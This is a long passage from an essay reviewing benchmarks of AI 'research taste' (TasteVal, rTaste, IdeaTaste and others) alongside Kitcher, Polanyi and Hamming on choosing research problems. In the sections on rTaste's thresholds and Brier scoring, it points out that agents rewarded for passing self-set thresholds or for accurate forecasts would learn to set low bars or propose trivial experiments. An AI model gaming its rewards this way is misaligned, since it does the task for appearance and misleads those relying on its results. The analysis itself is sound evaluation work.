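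One objection to the comparison with humans is that the researchers discussed their judgments and the models did not. The humans' advantage appeared only after discussion. When a strongly confident researcher had scored two proposals from different questions at least two points apart, other researchers agreed with the preference 59% of the time before discussion and 79% afterward. Fable 5 might therefore be about as good as a researcher who hasn't talked to anyone, though this comparison relies on different sets of pairs.

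The benchmark's creators accept that the models lost to researchers who had talked in pairs. They argue that giving a model longer to reason is a more principled test than staging a discussion, because a capable model should use the time better than a simple script that imitates a conversation. That design is reasonable, but only Fable 5 improved with longer reasoning in both formats, and the published results include no run in which models discussed their answers. The researchers' conditions weren't ideal either, since they had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion.

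### What a field gains when researchers choose differently

Suppose researchers did agree on a ranking. Direction A is viable with probability 0.6 and direction B with probability 0.4, independently, and half of a field's researchers are enough to make either one succeed if it is viable. If everyone works on A, the field succeeds with probability 0.6. If half work on each, it fails only when neither direction is viable, so it succeeds with probability

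$$1-(1-0.6)(1-0.4)=0.76.$$

The gain of 0.16 is the probability that B is viable and A isn't. But A is the better bet for each researcher, so rewarding agents for picking the better direction would teach all of them to choose A. Labels that reflect the uncertainty don't prevent this. If 60% of the labels favor A, a preference model will learn a score gap of only $\ln 1.5\approx 0.41$, but an agent trained to maximize that score will still choose A every time.

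The philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, worked out when a field should divide its effort between methods. He imagined chemists who could look for the structure of an important molecule either by taking X-ray photographs or by guessing and building models. They all agreed that X-rays were more promising, so they all used X-rays, and they still have not found the structure.

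In the simplest version of his model, $n$ of the $N$ chemists use method 1, which succeeds with probability $p_1(1-e^{-kn})$. The others use method 2, which succeeds with probability $p_2(1-e^{-k(N-n)})$. Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the chances of success with unlimited workers, and $k$ measures how quickly extra workers help. The best division is the one at which an additional chemist would add equally much to either method. Setting the two slopes equal gives

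$$n=\frac{kN+\ln p_1-\ln p_2}{2k}.$$

With ten chemists, $p_1=0.6$, $p_2=0.3$ and $k=0.2$, the formula gives 6.7. Seven chemists on the first method and three on the second succeed with probability 0.59, compared with 0.52 if all ten use the first. With $k=0.05$, the formula gives more than ten, so everyone should use the better method. Dividing the work therefore helps when a field has many workers, when extra workers quickly stop adding much, or when the methods are about equally promising. (Kitcher assumed that only one method can succeed, which makes division more attractive, but he says that dropping the assumption leads to similar conclusions.)

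Kuhn thought that a field needs its members to judge differently. Conor Mayo-Wilson's course handout *Discussion Questions* quotes him as arguing that a new theory gets a proper test only if some scientists work within it while others work within its rival, and that a shared algorithm for choosing theories would prevent this. *Kuhn's Risk-Spreading Argument and the Organization of Scientific Communities* (2012) traces the argument to a postscript Kuhn wrote in 1970.

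In a handout, Mayo-Wilson asks whether Kitcher would agree that scientists must value different things in order to pursue different theories. In Kitcher's model they don't have to, because selfishness can have the same effect. Suppose ten researchers each choose between directions A and B, and those whose direction succeeds share a prize equally. Four researchers are enough to give either direction its full chance of success, which is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. With six on A and four on B, each has an expected share of $0.6/6=0.4/4=0.10$. Anyone who switched would get less, so the division is stable even though all ten agree that A is more likely to work.

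This division is harder to reach, because if all ten researchers start on A, one who moves to B alone has no chance of success. Kitcher answers that laboratory directors can move a whole group to B at once.

A developer could use similar incentives for AI agents, for example by dividing each reward among the agents that chose the same direction. Rewarding every agent for the success of the whole field isn't enough if the agents can't coordinate. Suppose two copies of a model each control half of the researchers and can't communicate. Being identical, they both choose B with the same probability $b$, and the field succeeds with probability

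$$0.6+0.32\,b-0.52\,b^2.$$

The two copies can reach at most 0.65, at $b\approx0.31$. To reach 0.76, one copy needs the information that the other is working on A, or someone has to assign them different directions.

Polanyi would have objected to assigning directions from above. He compared science to a jigsaw puzzle, which helpers finish fastest if they work in sight of one another and each responds to the pieces others have just placed. A central authority would limit the group to what one person can see. As evidence, he described how Royal Society committees were asked in 1945 to list neglected subjects for British universities to develop. He served on the chemistry committee and found its list vague and trivial, and the exercise had almost no effect.

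Copies of a single model have more knowledge in common than Polanyi's scientists did, so a central assignment would waste less knowledge. But copies are also likely to make the same mistakes. If the model wrongly gives a third direction no chance of success, no agent will work on it under either a central assignment or a shared prize. A group of people with different tastes would probably include someone who tried it. The split-effort example therefore counts against using the same estimates for every agent and against rewarding each agent separately for the best choice, but it doesn't rule out training on a common standard.

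### How much signal disagreement leaves

A model can still learn from labels that raters disagree on. Suppose raters prefer one proposal in a pair 77% of the time, and a preference model starts by giving both the same score. With the pairwise loss, the average upward push on the preferred proposal's score is $0.77\times0.5-0.23\times0.5=0.27$, compared with 0.5 if every rater agreed. The training signal is about half as strong, but it still raises the score of the proposal most raters prefer, and it falls to zero only when raters are evenly divided.

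Raters who agree only 53% of the time may still have some skill. If every pair has a right answer and two raters independently pick it with probability $a$, they agree with probability $a^2+(1-a)^2$, which equals 0.53 when $a$ is about 0.62. A majority vote of 25 such raters would be right about 90% of the time. This works only if the disagreement comes from independent mistakes. If the raters value different things, a vote shows the most common preference, and adding raters won't bring the result closer to a right answer. The recorded discussions contain both kinds of disagreement, so pooling judgments should help with some pairs and not with others.

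Researchers also agree much more when one option is clearly worse. In TASTE, when confident researchers compared proposals from different questions, agreement after discussion was 64% overall and 79% for pairs with a gap of at least two points. Language models had already cut the proposals from 80 candidates per question to 3 and then polished them. Agreement would probably be higher on an unfiltered set with more obviously bad ideas.

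Polanyi defended independent choice, but he also thought that scientists largely share a sense of what isn't worth pursuing. His example is a 1947 paper in which the distinguished physicist Lord Rayleigh reported that hydrogen atoms could transfer surprisingly large amounts of energy to a metal wire. The physicists Polanyi asked couldn't find an error in the experiments, but none of them believed the result or thought the experiments worth repeating. Polanyi concluded that they had missed nothing by ignoring the paper.

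Screening out bad directions could help a lot even if researchers disagree about all the others. In the example with 40 GPU-hours, a judge that removed a third of the directions, all of them hopeless, would raise the success rate from 74% to 88% without having to rank the rest.

However, shared opinions about untested ideas can be wrong. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) followed up an experiment in which reviewers rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human experts. In the follow-up, 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea from one of the two sources. They wrote short papers, which other experts reviewed without knowing whose idea each was. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas, and the model's earlier advantage disappeared. A judge trained on the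 first ratings would have learned a preference for the model's ideas that the finished projects didn't support.

A screen can also remove valuable ideas. In the 1920s and 1930s, calculations seemed to show that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces, and most geologists rejected continental drift. Kitcher argues that the field was better off because a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on the idea. A developer could allow for such cases by assigning a small share of agents to directions the judge rejects.

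## Whether choosing experiments under a fixed score counts as research judgment

TasteVal, the benchmark that Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026, has models and human experts work on the same problem with the same metric. Whoever reaches a given score with less computing has the better "experimental research taste". The benchmark relies on the fact that researchers can usually agree on who used less computing to reach a score, even when they can't agree on which of two proposals is better. The best models have overtaken the experts on this measure.

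Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, replied that the evaluation measures metric optimization. Both that description and "experimental taste" are accurate for what a model does in TasteVal, because improving a metric with limited computing requires choosing experiments well. If choosing experiments under a fixed score is most of research judgment, the result suggests that AI agents may soon be able to direct much of AI research themselves, but if it is a separate skill, the result doesn't show whether they can.

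### How TasteVal works

Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks private so that models can't train on them, but they published an example in which the goal is to pick 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small language model on the selection. The score is that model's average error when it predicts clean text, with every language counting equally. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu. Much of the pool is menus, cookie notices and spam.

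The model under test, called the Researcher, only designs experiments and interprets results. In the example, it starts by giving each language an equal share of about 55.5 million unfiltered tokens, which means repeating the Zulu text four or five times. It gets back an error for each of the nine languages. It then has to decide whether to filter out junk, repeat the Zulu text less often, change the learning rate, or try something else.

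A separate model, the Coder, writes and runs the code. It is Claude Opus 4.8 in every run, including those of the human experts, and it is not allowed to interpret results or suggest next steps in its reports. A monitoring model rejects any experiment description so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions itself. This setup keeps coding skill mostly out of the comparison. Separating the roles doesn't seem to hurt models' performance, since Opus 4.8 did about as well when it filled both.

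Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100 GPU and at most 120 hours of real time. The Researcher runs one experiment at a time and sees a validation score after each, but not the test score. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, generally with six attempts per task. They also recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard.

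Their main metric is the compute multiplier. Let $s^*$ be the best score that both the model and the expert reached, and let $C(s^*)$ be the number of GPU-hours each of them needed to reach it. Then

$$m=\frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s^*)}{C_{\text{model}}(s^*)}.$$

If the expert needs 40 GPU-hours to reach a score and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. A weak model that spends all 40 hours reaching a score the expert had after 4 hours gets 0.1. (A direct comparison becomes uninformative far from the experts' level. The oldest models are therefore compared with GPT-4 and the newest with Claude Opus 5, and a conversion factor links both to the experts.)

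The performance multiplier is the Researcher's final score after 40 GPU-hours, on a scale where a naive solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1. It doesn't measure how quickly the Researcher reached that score.

### Two doubling times

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest compute multiplier, 2.3. The 95% confidence interval is wide (1.15 to 4.37) because there are few tasks and a model's multipliers on different tasks often differ by orders of magnitude. Opus 5.5 ran on only seven of the eight tasks. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

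Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any one model's figure. Until December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14.0 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (interval 1.7 to 5.0). When they varied the method, the typical estimate stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months. The final score, however, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration.

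The two measures can diverge because work on a fixed problem has diminishing returns. Suppose an expert's score after $C$ GPU-hours is

$$s(C)=1-0.15\,\log_2\frac{40}{C},$$

so that every doubling of computing adds 0.15. The expert has 0.70 after 10 hours, 0.85 after 20 and 1 after 40. A model that finishes at 0.70 has got as far in 40 hours as the expert did in 10, so its compute multiplier is 0.25. A later model that finishes at 0.85 has a multiplier of 0.5. The final score rose by about a fifth, while the multiplier doubled.

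A model that ends with score $s$ has a multiplier of $2^{(s-1)/0.15}$ on this curve. The slope of 0.15 is illustrative, chosen because it roughly matches the published results. The table compares the curve with those results, extending the curve beyond 40 hours for scores above 1.

| Model | Final score | Measured compute multiplier | Multiplier on the illustrative curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
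| o1 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.01 | 0.84 | 1.05 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.11 | 1.29 | 1.66 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.14 | 2.30 | 1.91 |

Now let the final score double every 14.6 months without ever speeding up. On the same curve, the doubling time of the compute multiplier is

$$\frac{0.15\times 14.6}{s\ln 2}\approx\frac{3.2}{s}\ \text{months}.$$

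The doubling time is about 14 months at a score of 0.22, where GPT-4 and o1 were, and about 3 months at a score near 1. Steady growth in the final score could therefore produce both published doubling times.

The real curves differ from task to task, so this doesn't prove that nothing changed in December 2025. But the statistical test for a break is whether two straight lines fit better than one, and they would also fit better if the trend were a smooth upward curve. The three-month figure can correctly describe how much computing models save, which is what matters to a laboratory short of chips, even if the models didn't suddenly get better at choosing experiments.

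The measures can also rank models differently. In one variant, Opus 5 had to keep thinking while its experiments ran. It reached a higher final score than Opus 5.5 (1.29 against 1.14) but a slightly lower compute multiplier (2.11 against 2.30). The intervals overlap on both measures.

### What the stronger models did differently

Older models such as o1 usually found one working solution and then spent the rest of the budget adjusting its settings. Newer ones are more likely to keep finding improvements. After 30 GPU-hours, 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's attempts still improved, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

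One variant of Opus 5 had to keep thinking until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. With the extra time, it often predicted an experiment's numerical result and listed the conditions under which it would stop the experiment. It also searched the literature much more widely. Its compute multiplier was 1.38 times that of ordinary Opus 5 on the six tasks compared, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes 1, which would mean no improvement.

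These are recognizable research habits, but they didn't lead to new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5 search the literature and sort 540 submitted solutions into four classes. "Tuned" solutions adjust the settings of a known recipe, "composed" ones combine known components in a new way, "modified" ones change the structure of a component, and "invented" ones contain a component not found in the literature. Attempts with a multiplier below 0.5 mostly produced tuned solutions, and those above it mostly produced composed ones. Modified solutions were rare before GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the 540 solutions fell into the invented class, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful attempts.

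The paper attributes progress on TasteVal to "shallow and moderate optimization", which seems close to Hadfield-Menell's objection. But the experts didn't invent anything either. Their submissions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. The finding therefore reflects the tasks more than a difference between models and people. With 40 GPU-hours and a clear metric, combining known methods well is probably the sensible approach, and a task that rewards it can't show whether a model would recognize a problem that needs a new method.

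### The four decisions in TasteVal

TasteVal holds problem selection completely fixed, as Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge. The Researcher in the example does not have to judge whether a better mixture of nine languages is worth finding, and would have no way to act on a judgment that it isn't.

The main experiment also fixes the measure, more firmly than AIRS-Bench does. An agent in AIRS-Bench must write its own validation code, whereas a TasteVal Researcher gets a validation set like the test set and an official score after every submission. The designers chose tasks with quick scoring and little noise, and acknowledge that real research problems rarely offer such a clean signal.

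They therefore made "messy" versions of four tasks. The description mentioned a hidden score but did not explain how the software computes it, and the Researcher received no validation data, validation scores or scoring script. Opus 5's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, but a loss of about half is plausible.

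In almost every messy attempt, the models built their own evaluation sets. Opus 5 often looked for public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, which often predicted the test score poorly. In the language example, that would mean evaluating on unfiltered web pages when the real test uses clean text. Opus 5 was apparently better at choosing a measure, but that measure was a stand-in for a metric somebody else had already set.

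Surprising results come up in ordinary TasteVal attempts, and the experts still handled them better. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

Suppose the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of 0.01. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.014, so a change with no effect will appear to improve the score by at least 0.01 about 24% of the time. A researcher who doesn't know how much identical runs vary can't tell whether such a result needs explaining. Fable 5.1 still got a multiplier of 1.72 without the habit of measuring this variation, perhaps because the low-noise scoring made it less necessary.

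Noticing a surprise also requires an expectation. In a separate test covering 1,173 experiments, models read a task, the earlier results from an attempt and the description of the next experiment, then predicted its validation score. The test divided each error by the typical change between scores earlier in the same attempt. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.608, and noise alone would leave an error of about 0.211. The best models have closed roughly half of the gap between the two. On the current trend, they would close 90% of it by about October 2030, which is much slower progress than the three-month doubling time suggests. The test measures only how accurate the forecasts are, not whether a model investigates when one turns out wrong.

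TasteVal tests the decision to abandon an experiment or a method, since a Researcher can cancel an experiment while it runs and give up a method at any time. Experts cancelled about 11% of the experiments they proposed, Opus 5.5 about 7% and Fable 5.1 under 3%. Fable 5.1 tended to put several training runs into one experiment and usually cancelled only because of a bug, while experts typically changed one thing at a time. Opus 5 cancelled about 6% of its experiments under normal conditions and 15% when it had to keep thinking. More cancelling isn't necessarily better, since Opus 5.5 beat the experts while cancelling a smaller share of its experiments.

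No Researcher can abandon the problem, because the rules require each one to use the entire GPU budget. A person who realized after 15 hours that the remaining improvements weren't worth having could not save the other 25 hours for a different question.

The benchmark therefore mainly tests experiment choice, along with small versions of noticing a surprise and dropping an approach. These are a substantial part of researchers' daily work. Calling them mere metric optimization understates them, because an agent could optimize a metric by trying settings at random, and Opus 5.5 beat experts who know how to do much better than that. But the result gives no direct evidence about choosing problems, and only the messy versions give evidence about choosing measures.

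### What people infer from the result

Jaffe and Sherburn state these limits clearly, but some uses of their result depend on ignoring them or assuming they don't apply. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, cited TasteVal, along with recent results in mathematics, as a reason he now expects fully self-improving AI to become possible in 2027 rather than 2028. Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) points out that a multiplier of 2.3 doesn't mean a model is 2.3 times better than a researcher at research in general, and that the models didn't have to choose a scientific problem or train a successor.

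The TasteVal paper puts the new doubling time into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how fast AI might develop. The results depend on the assumption that the unmeasured parts of research taste, such as deciding which problems matter, improve as fast relative to general capability as the measured part. Some simulations produce a "taste-only singularity", in which better research taste alone makes each doubling of research speed arrive sooner than the last. With the new doubling time, the share of simulations in which this happens rises from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028.

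Jaffe and Sherburn call these naive extrapolations, not forecasts, and say they are upper bounds if the unmeasured parts improve more slowly. The choice of name has practical consequences here because "research taste" suggests a single ability in which one part can stand in for the rest, while "metric optimization" gives no reason to expect this.

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, describe analyses of experimental taste as showing that AI's ability to "self-direct research" has doubled every three months. TasteVal doesn't measure self-direction, since every Researcher works toward a goal it was given. The difference seems to matter, because on SnyderBench, Hall and Myers's own political science benchmark, the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published but mostly failed to pick better questions.

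Claude Opus 5 shows a similar gap. It roughly matched the best experts on TasteVal, with a compute multiplier of 1.29 and an interval that includes 1, but in the study by Baig and colleagues it did about as well as chance at predicting which proposals AI safety researchers had preferred. The tests differ in more than the kind of judgment they require. A TasteVal Researcher gets results to learn from, while a model judging proposals gets none, and preferences may lack the definite answer that a score provides. The contrast still counts against treating a high compute multiplier as evidence of good judgment about proposals.

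It's also unclear how the models learned to choose experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that AI companies may not yet be training for experimental taste directly, so the improvement could be a by-product of general progress. That would support the view that models can learn some research skills while being trained for other rewards. But most of the companies' training tasks aren't public, and if a model has practiced on thousands of scored machine-learning problems, its skill at choosing experiments is unlikely to be a by-product.

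### Results that would change the assessment

If the compute multiplier keeps doubling over several generations of models while the models' choice of questions stays the same, that would be evidence against treating TasteVal as a test of research judgment in general. Hall and Myers report an early sign of this pattern, though they compared the models with one researcher's work in one field.

Someone who regards choosing experiments under a fixed score as metric optimization would have reason to reconsider if TasteVal results predicted how well models choose problems. A simple correlation wouldn't be enough, because more capable models tend to do better at nearly everything. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of general ability, and this relation fits the published results closely. A better test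 would compare models with similar general ability but different multipliers. If the models that chose experiments better also chose better problems, it would be harder to treat choosing experiments and choosing problems as separate skills.

The messy tasks could provide evidence sooner. The experts worked only with the explicit metric, so Opus 5's multiplier of 0.54 compares a model without the metric to people who had it. If the experts also needed about twice as much compute without the metric, Opus 5 would again be about level with them, and would depend on a given score no more than they do. If they did almost as well without it, much of the model's apparent taste would come from having the score. Testing this would require new experts, because the original ones have already seen the metric.

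TasteVal could also test more of research judgment directly by giving a Researcher several problems, one shared budget of 40 GPU-hours, and permission to drop any of the problems. Experts would work under the same rules. As with problems A and B, somebody would still have to decide beforehand how much solving each one is worth.

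## Choosing a problem when none is given

Researchers who choose their own problems aren't given a list of options or told how valuable each one is. The best-known advice on how to choose comes from Richard Hamming, a mathematician who spent thirty years at Bell Labs. In his 1986 talk *You and Your Research*, he argued that anyone who wants to do important work has to work on important problems, and that most scientists don't. He recalled that the chemists he ate lunch with soon stopped welcoming him after he asked what the important problems in their field were and, later, which of those they were working on.

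Hamming considered a problem important only if there was a way to attack it, however large its consequences. Time travel, teleportation and antigravity would all change the world, but he said nobody at Bell Labs worked on them because nobody had a way to attack them. He thought the best scientists keep ten or twenty important problems in mind and drop everything else when they come across an idea that might open one up. Hamming was describing successful people from memory, so his talk doesn't show how many others had the same habits and failed. He also didn't explain how to recognize a good attack before trying it.

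The psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi tried to observe art students as they chose a problem, in a study published as *The Creative Vision* (1976). They showed 31 male students in Chicago, one at a time, a table with 27 objects and asked each to arrange some of them on a second table and draw them. The researchers noted how many objects each student handled, how closely he examined them, how unusual his choices were, and whether he kept changing his plan after he started drawing. Art experts tended to rate the drawings as more original when the student had explored more.

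About seven years later, the students who had explored more were also somewhat more likely to have succeeded as artists, though many of the group had given up art. The sample was small and came from one school. Students who handled more objects may simply have cared more about the work, which could explain both their better drawings and their later careers. The experimenters also left only part of the problem open, since they chose the objects and asked for a drawing.

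### Experiments proposed from a recent paper

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave AI agents a similarly partly open task. Each agent read one of seven papers on natural-language processing, together with its code, and proposed five small experiments. The instructions told it to use the paper as inspiration and choose its own questions and methods. It didn't have to improve the paper's metric. The papers dated from August or September 2026, so there was little follow-up work for an agent to find and repeat.

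Each experiment was meant to show, using few resources, whether a direction deserved a larger study. The agent wrote down a hypothesis and a "registered event", defined as a particular statistic passing a particular threshold. It then stated how likely the event was and ranked its five experiments from most to least worth pursuing.

Six models each worked both as a single agent and as a team of two proposers, a critic and a lead. One of the 84 runs produced nothing because the model's provider refused the requests, and the other 83 produced 415 proposed experiments. Two strong models then tried to carry out all 415, with at most 45 minutes on one data-center GPU per experiment, and got results for 412. The great strength of this design is that it tests even the experiments the agents ranked last, since a researcher who picks one project normally never finds out how the others would have gone.

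Three language models audited the results. An experiment counted as sound if most auditors found it valid and faithful to its description, and as valuable if their median rating was at least 2 on a 0-to-3 scale. It counted as new if neither of two models that searched the literature found close earlier work. Of the 415 experiments, 194 met all three conditions.

Of those 194, 73 also went beyond the paper and weren't obvious. To count, at least two of three model reviewers had to say that the experiment extended the paper or opened a new direction, and that at most two of ten researchers in the area would have listed the idea among their first ten follow-ups. Most proposals were more conventional. Two thirds built on the paper, 24% checked one of its claims, and 5% opened a direction that the paper only suggested. One paper described a faster way of generating text and argued in an appendix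 that the method was correct. All eight runs by the four larger models listed the same check of that argument first.

| Model | Sound, valuable and new, out of five (alone / team) | Beyond the paper and not obvious | Threshold applied to a confidence bound | Registered event occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.6 / 3.3 | 42 of 70 | 59 of 70 | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.0 / 3.7 | 42 of 70 | 63 of 70 | 30% |
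| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.4 / 2.9 | 7 of 70 | 1 of 70 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3 / 3.1 | 10 of 65 | 4 of 65 | 48% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.7 / 2.0 | 13 of 70 | 10 of 70 | 29% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0.1 / 1.0 | 12 of 70 | 0 of 70 | 38% |

The four larger models proposed similar numbers of good experiments but very different kinds. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two thirds of the good experiments that went beyond the paper and weren't obvious, but the reviewers more often recommended a larger study after experiments by Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Teams produced 0.71 more good experiments out of five than single agents, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.10 to 1.52, and a team's run cost about $24, compared with $15 for a single agent's.

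### Picking the best of five

Choosing an experiment requires ranking the candidates as well as proposing good ones. The agent's first choice was also the auditors' favorite in 38% of runs, compared with 20% expected from a random pick. But it beat the much simpler rule of taking whichever experiment the agent wrote down first by only 3 percentage points, with an interval from −8 to 15. The study therefore doesn't show that ranking the experiments added anything, though a useful gain remains possible.

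Agents tended to write their obvious ideas first. To find the obvious follow-ups, Kanke had each model list ten experiments after reading only the paper. The first experiment on the agent's own list matched one of these in 61% of runs, and the fifth did in 35%. In 47% of runs the agent then ranked its first experiment top. These agents often settled on the first thing they had thought of, whereas the art students whose drawings the experts found most original had kept exploring before they settled on an arrangement.

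The auditors' favorite is also a questionable target for the agents to match. The auditors knew how each experiment had turned out, and they favored obvious follow-ups and experiments whose registered event had occurred. An agent that preferred risky questions would have matched their favorites less often. The agents also knew that all five experiments would run regardless of their rankings, so a careless ranking had no consequences for them.

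### How the threshold changes the success rate

It is natural to read a registered event as the success of an experiment. By that measure, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 52% of their sound experiments, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol in 25%. Much of the gap probably comes from how the models defined success. Suppose an experiment finds an improvement of 6 percentage points with a standard error of 1.5. The 95% confidence interval is

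$$6 \pm 1.96\times 1.5 \approx [3.1,\ 8.9].$$

On the same data, an agent that registered "the improvement exceeds 5 points" can succeed while one that registered "the lower end of the confidence interval exceeds 5 points" fails. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol nearly always chose the stricter form, and the other models rarely did. Across all the models, the registered event occurred in 45% of sound experiments with a plain threshold and in 22% of those with a threshold on a confidence bound.

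The level of the threshold matters too. In four runs, the agents tested whether a model's own prediction errors damage its generated text more than random errors of the same size. The reviewers read all four results as support for the hypothesis, but only three agents passed their own tests. Those three had set the threshold at a difference of 5 points, and the fourth had set it at 8. More generally, half of the sound experiments whose event did not occur still gave informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis, and a fifth of those whose event occurred were inconclusive.

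A developer who rewarded agents for passing their own thresholds would therefore teach them to set low ones. Rewarding accurate forecasts has a related problem. Kanke measured the forecasts by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. An agent that correctly believes an event has probability $p$, and says so, can expect a score of

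$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

Lower scores are better: a toss-up scores 0.25, and a near-certainty with $p=0.95$ scores about 0.05. The easiest way to get a good score is to propose experiments whose outcomes everybody can guess, but those are hardly worth running.

The agents' forecasts scored 0.192 on average (lower is better), compared with 0.240 for always predicting the typical success rate. But a fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the five descriptions, did about as well. Reading the code and searching the literature therefore gave the agents no measurable advantage in predicting their own experiments.

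Language models assigned every label in this study, including "valuable" and "not obvious", and two of the three auditors were also among the models tested. The auditors were fairly good at finding errors: they flagged 8 of 10 experiments in which another model had planted a defect, and none of the originals. They agreed moderately about research value, but the two judges agreed little better than chance on novelty, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.27 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). No human researcher rated the experiments or proposed any for comparison. Since Baig and colleagues found that models judging AI safety proposals did little better than chance at matching human preferences, the figure of 194 might be quite different with human auditors.

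### Comparing proposals with what a community published

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used the choices of human researchers as its standard. Agents searched the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas: machine-learning systems, code generation, world models (models that predict how an environment will change) and automated research. The agents wrote over 90,000 research proposals, which Zhong and colleagues compared with the papers that researchers published in the same areas between January and August 2026.

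The comparison of ideas works on short summaries. One language model reduces each proposal and paper to a contribution type, a problem, a motivation, an approach and a research plan. For each of the five parts, another model judges whether a 2026 paper agrees with any of the most similar proposals. Agreement on a rare feature counts for more. If $p_i$ is the share of human papers that agree with another human paper on part $i$, the weight of that part is

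$$w_i=-\log_2 p_i.$$

Among papers on machine-learning systems, 28% share a problem with another paper and 4% share an approach, so the weights are about 1.8 for the problem and 4.6 for the approach.

Zhong and colleagues compared the agents with the level at which human papers match one another, which is itself far from perfect. The agents reached 18% of that level on ideas and 26% on the literature they cited. The gap stayed wide when the researchers let some groups of proposals grow as large as the human literature, which suggests that it is not fully explained by 300 proposals being too few to cover a field with thousands of papers.

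They conclude that models can mostly identify what to work on but fall short in deciding how to do it. The table averages their detailed results for two models over the four areas and four ways of instructing the agents, and gives the share of 2026 papers that had a match.

| Matched by | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other 2026 papers | 24.3% | 35.9% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
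| Llama 4 Scout | 6.4% | 12.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.04% |

Models match problems more often than approaches, but so do people, because a problem is broader and so easier to agree on. As a percentage of the human level, DeepSeek-V4-Flash falls from 8% on problems to 5% on approaches and 1% on plans, which fits the conclusion. Llama 4 Scout does not fit it, since it rises from 26% on problems to 31% on approaches. Both models are also far below the human level on problems.

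DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposed work on a wide range of problems mainly when its agents were given topics. In automated research, the human papers covered 200 different tasks. An equally large set of the model's proposals covered 36 when the agents received only a general description of the field. The number rose to 125 when each agent received a topic, and to 192 when agents with topics could also read one another's earlier proposals.

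### Whether agreeing with the community is good judgment

A match with a later paper shows that some researchers thought a similar problem was worth months of their time. They may have been wrong, and matching can't detect a good problem that everyone overlooked. The charity researcher's problem, which started from a strange pair of search results on one website, might well match no later paper.

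Zhong and colleagues asked eleven reviewers to rate 96 proposals from six models and 96 human papers from 2026 without knowing which were which. Llama 4 Scout, which matched the most human ideas, received the lowest overall rating of the six models, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few and received the highest, 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5. These ratings are rough because each model had only 16 proposals, but matching human ideas wasn't a reliable sign of quality.

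Zhong and colleagues still see unmatched proposals as weaker directions, because reviewers thought them less likely to succeed than matched ones (47 against 54 out of 100). But the two groups' overall ratings were nearly the same (38 and 39), and human papers without a match did slightly better on expected success than those with one. Reviewers also guessed AI authorship in 86% of their reviews of proposals, so the sources were not well hidden. The human papers were all completed and published projects, while nobody had tried the proposals.

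The comparison is also somewhat unfair because a paper from August 2026 can respond to one from January that the agents couldn't read. This may explain part of the gap between the agents and the human level, but not why the two models trained before 2026 reached about 26% of that level on ideas while the four newer ones reached about 14%, even though the newer ones may have seen some of the papers in training.

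Rewarding a model for agreeing with the community would mostly teach it to anticipate what others are about to do. This could be useful to a group that wants to keep up with its competitors, but across a whole field it would lead to the same crowding as a reward based on citations.

### Better designs, but not usually better questions

In political science, Hall and Myers evaluated the choice of question separately from the study's design. They asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, going back to GPT-3.5, to propose a causal study of American politics. Each model tried 15 times after reading summaries of 22 papers by the political economist James Snyder. Doctoral students and language models then compared the proposals with condensed versions of highly cited papers by Snyder, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly, and which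 study would teach more about something important if nobody yet knew the answers.

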